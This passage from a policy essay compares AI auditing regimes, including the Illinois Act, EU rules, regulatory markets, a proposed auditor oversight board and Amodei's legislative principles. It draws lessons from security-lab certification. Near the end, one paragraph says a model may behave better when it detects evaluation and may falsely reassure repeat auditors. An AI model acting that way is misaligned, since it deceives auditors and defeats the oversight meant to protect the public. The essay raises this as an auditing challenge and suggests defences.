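The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, will require the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from January 2028. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California and New York also have laws for such developers but do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

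Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party". The fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, since the Act allows it. The American security scheme rested on the same assumption in 1999. A developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different firm the next year.

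The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but assigns no agency to check it. No one licenses auditors under the Act or has the power to remove them. The penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers. An auditor who approved a bad framework would face only ordinary legal liability, such as a fraud claim.

The rules on reporting are stronger. The report must list the people who did the audit, describe their methods and conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish it within 30 days, and must describe and justify any redactions as far as it safely can. The auditor sees unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act, but state officials have a right only to the redacted report. A clause on public records mentions unredacted copies held by officials, so legislators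 may have expected officials to receive some. Under the Common Criteria, the certification body always read the full report.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework must cover ten topics, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the developer decides where that point lies. A developer that promises little could therefore pass a strict audit. Calder had similar freedom when it wrote its security target.

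### The European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets most makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, assess their own products. Makers of some biometric systems must use an outside assessment body if they have not followed approved technical standards, and they can choose any approved body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority assesses it and the maker cannot choose the assessor.

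General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, with a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, including after release, if they can find any. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that the shortage of evaluators could limit this requirement. The Act also lets the EU's AI Office appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

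| Rule | Who chooses | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer may pay | No provision | No provision |
| EU assessment bodies | Usually the maker | Not stated, but the Act mentions fees | National authority | National authority |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Not stated | No provision | No provision |

### Private regulators with a government licence

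In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". As *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) summarises the idea, a government sets targets for AI companies and licenses private regulators, and each company must hire one of these regulators to show that it meets the targets. The regulators compete for clients and may have powers of their own, such as imposing fines. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition would produce better ways of detecting unsafe behaviour.

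British laboratories also held licences and competed for clients, mostly on price and speed. Vendors had little reason to pay for a more thorough test. In a regulatory market, by contrast, the government is supposed to judge results, so it should eventually see worse results among a lenient regulator's clients. That could work for common harms such as fraud, but it would not work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there would be no results to judge until it was too late.

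An early form of California's bill SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI systems and might have protected the developers of certified models in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Such protection would have made a certificate more valuable, but it would also have reduced developers' share of the loss from a missed danger, giving them less reason to choose a strict auditor. In the earlier example, Calder preferred the strict laboratory only if Calder itself bore more than about 38% of the loss from a missed flaw.

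A later version would have created a state commission to write standards, with procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration (California State Assembly). The more modest law that California adopted in September 2026 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry and bars unregistered people and firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

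According to the digest of AB 1405 published by CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if their interests would impair their objectivity. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Officials will probably find it easier to prove that an auditor took a job with a client than that it tested carelessly, just as the FCC found it easier to act on laboratories' owners.

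The agency estimated that the version of the registry in a 2025 bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025)). The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", arguing that a registry without objective standards would allow audits of uneven quality (Citizen Portal). The concern is reasonable, since even accredited security laboratories differed in how hard they looked for flaws. But without a registry the quality would be just as uneven, and nobody could strike off the worst auditors.

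### Paying regulators to be vigilant

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety precautions saves money and moves faster, but risks a disaster. The interesting cases are in what the paper calls the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if companies took precautions but competition pushes them not to.

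Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, good tests cost the regulator one unit of money and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor tests catch nobody. Companies can see how hard their regulator tests before they decide how careful to be. Over time, companies and regulators copy whichever of their peers do best.

The government could pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, but this fails. Companies behave well when their regulator has good tests, so a good regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the one unit it spent on the tests. Regulators then stop investing in tests, and companies go back to neglecting safety.

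The alternative is to pay every regulator an amount *g* and take it back from any regulator that misses an unsafe company. If companies respond to good testing, investing in it pays when

$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{1 - p_l^2}$$

Here *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of a poor and a good regulator before the government's payment, and *p*ₗ is the poor regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. The paper squares this chance, apparently because two companies are racing and the regulator must catch both. In the main example the profits differ by one unit and *p*ₗ is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough, and the paper uses 1.2.

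This payment does not work if companies cut corners regardless of what the regulator does. A good regulator then keeps it only 0.6² = 36% of the time, so it is worth 0.43 on average, less than the cost of the tests. To cover that cost, the payment would have to exceed about 2.8. Bova and colleagues warn that very large payments also keep regulators strict where the risk is low, which slows companies down for little benefit.

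The result depends on the strong assumptions that the government can force every company to use a regulator, that companies can tell a good regulator from a poor one, and that the government finds out whenever a regulator misses something. The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting the companies choose, so it has no counterpart to laboratory shopping.

The security schemes came nowhere near the third assumption. GAO found in 2006 that nobody had even collected the laboratories' records of flaws. A small extension of the model, which is not in the paper, shows how much this matters. If the government learns of only a share *m* of the misses, the condition becomes

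$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{m\,(1 - p_l^2)}$$

When the government learns of only one miss in five, the payment must exceed 5 instead of 1. If a lenient regulator also attracts extra clients worth one unit, the payment must exceed 10. Vigilance pay therefore depends on the government checking the regulators' work, and it becomes very expensive when companies can choose their regulator.

### An auditor for the auditors

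In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account, and that accountability also depended heavily on how the surrounding institutions worked. Among other things, they suggested a board to oversee AI auditors, like the one Congress created for financial auditors in 2002.

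*Frontier AI Auditing* develops the idea in much more detail. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and founded AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that could do such audits themselves, although not every contributor endorses everything in the paper.

The paper proposes auditing a whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, at one of four assurance levels. Level 1 is roughly the best of current practice. At level 2, which the paper recommends as the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own claims. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Like the Common Criteria's assurance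 levels, these levels measure how thorough the examination was, not how safe the product is, and the public could easily confuse the two.

A non-profit board would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. The government would approve the board's standards, and many of its members would come from outside both industries. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by someone who sells audits, gives a commercial reason for rules, that careless auditors undercut careful ones. Anderson made the same complaint about laboratories.

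### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The embedded evaluators would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, had already begun embedding evaluators voluntarily, and a White House accord encourages other developers to do something similar.

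The main weakness of the voluntary arrangement is that the company can end it. A legal duty would fix that, but it would not by itself stop a developer from picking evaluators it expected to be friendly. Legislators would have to decide separately who picks the evaluators.

Somebody has to act on what evaluators find, whoever picks them. Miranda Bogen, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, says that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In Gujarat, too, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the factories that the regulator was prepared to shut.

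Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Amodei runs one of the companies that the rules would cover, so an outsider might suspect that they would suit Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since lock makers helped write lock standards that ignored bumping. To support it in this case, a critic would have to show which of Amodei's rules would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

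### Which safeguards the record supports

The laboratory record is most useful on the choice of auditor. Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they want standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop for a favourable one. The history suggests going further and having a public body assign the auditor, although this is an inference, and the trial in Gujarat changed several other rules at the same time.

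A public body can assign a private auditor without doing any testing itself, which addresses the usual objection that governments are slow, as the NSA was. It could approve several firms in advance and keep each with a developer for two or three years, so that the auditors have time to learn the company's systems.

Brundage and colleagues also say that banning payment that depends on results is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work. They list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. They recommend none of them yet, because there is so little evidence, but call for progress by the end of 2026. Even a 1% levy on five developers with revenue of only $500 million each would raise $25 million a year. Illinois already has a way to collect such money, because it charges large developers a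 share of the cost of running its Act, but it does not use the money to pay auditors. A fund would achieve little if developers still chose who received the money.

The paper also proposes repeat testing. Its oversight board could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first, and compare the conclusions. No security scheme did this routinely, though it would have shown officials which laboratories missed things. The difficulty is finding enough auditors. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the state has ordered an audit from a profession that does not exist. If five developers each had one audit a year, repeating a fifth of them would add one audit, which the field could probably manage. But with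 only one comparison a year, it would take a long time to expose a careless firm.

Illinois already requires a signed report, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures improved financial audits. By contrast, the public never learned which laboratory had passed the card terminals that later failed. Naming the auditor is less useful if the developer can redact the evidence, as METR's review of Anthropic showed. Brundage and colleagues propose giving regulators the full report in some cases and sending disputes over redactions to arbitration.

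The oversight board could fine auditors as well as remove them, and the laboratory record supports having both penalties. No Common Criteria laboratory is known to have lost its licence for poor testing, and officials will be even less willing to remove an auditor when only a handful exist. A fine or a compulsory repeat audit is easier to impose, and the earlier calculation suggests that either can deter carelessness if it costs several times what the auditor gains by being careless.

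Liability is the hardest of these to settle from the record, which contains no known case of a laboratory paying damages for a missed flaw. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors are small compared with the harm a model could do, and might refuse to examine the riskiest models. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains liable. It would make sense to keep the developer fully liable even after a good audit, since the developer decides whether to release the model.

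### Where the comparison weakens

An AI auditor has far fewer possible clients than a security laboratory. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor would need seven clients paying equal fees to keep each at or below 15%, and even METR has worked with only five developers on risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. Having few developers also makes oversight easier, because a regulator with five or ten audits a year could read every report closely, which NIAP's overstretched reviewers could not do.

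AI models also change much faster than firewalls, and some developers change them without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as management once or twice a year, examining each major release separately and monitoring the models' behaviour automatically. By that reasoning, Illinois's yearly audit suits a company's procedures better than its models.

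AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria, unlike evaluators under the Common Criteria, who had an agreed method. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build tests that measure what they are supposed to, and finds little agreement on the main risks. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Without agreed criteria, leniency is harder to punish, because an auditor accused of a shallow test can reply that nobody knows what a thorough one looks like. The pace of change also makes prescribed tests riskier than they were for firewalls, since they could be out of date by the time everyone agreed on them.

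An AI model, unlike a firewall, may behave better when it is being evaluated. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected tests, but engineers had programmed them to do so, whereas a model may learn to do it in training without anyone intending it. Although repeat testing is a good defence against a careless auditor, it may not expose this behaviour, because the model may detect the second test too and falsely reassure both auditors. Auditors would need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use or an examination of its internal workings.

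The last difference is that the people at risk may not be buyers. A hospital can refuse to buy a firewall, and in Lerner and Tirole's model buyers' scepticism drives sellers to strict certifiers. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist planned with an AI model's help may never have used the model, and its customers may have been happy with it. Insurers could stand in for such people, as they did for the victims of electrical fires, but only up to the limits of their policies. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An insurer whose policy paid out at most $100 million would bear less than a tenth of that damage, and would care no more than the developer about the rest.
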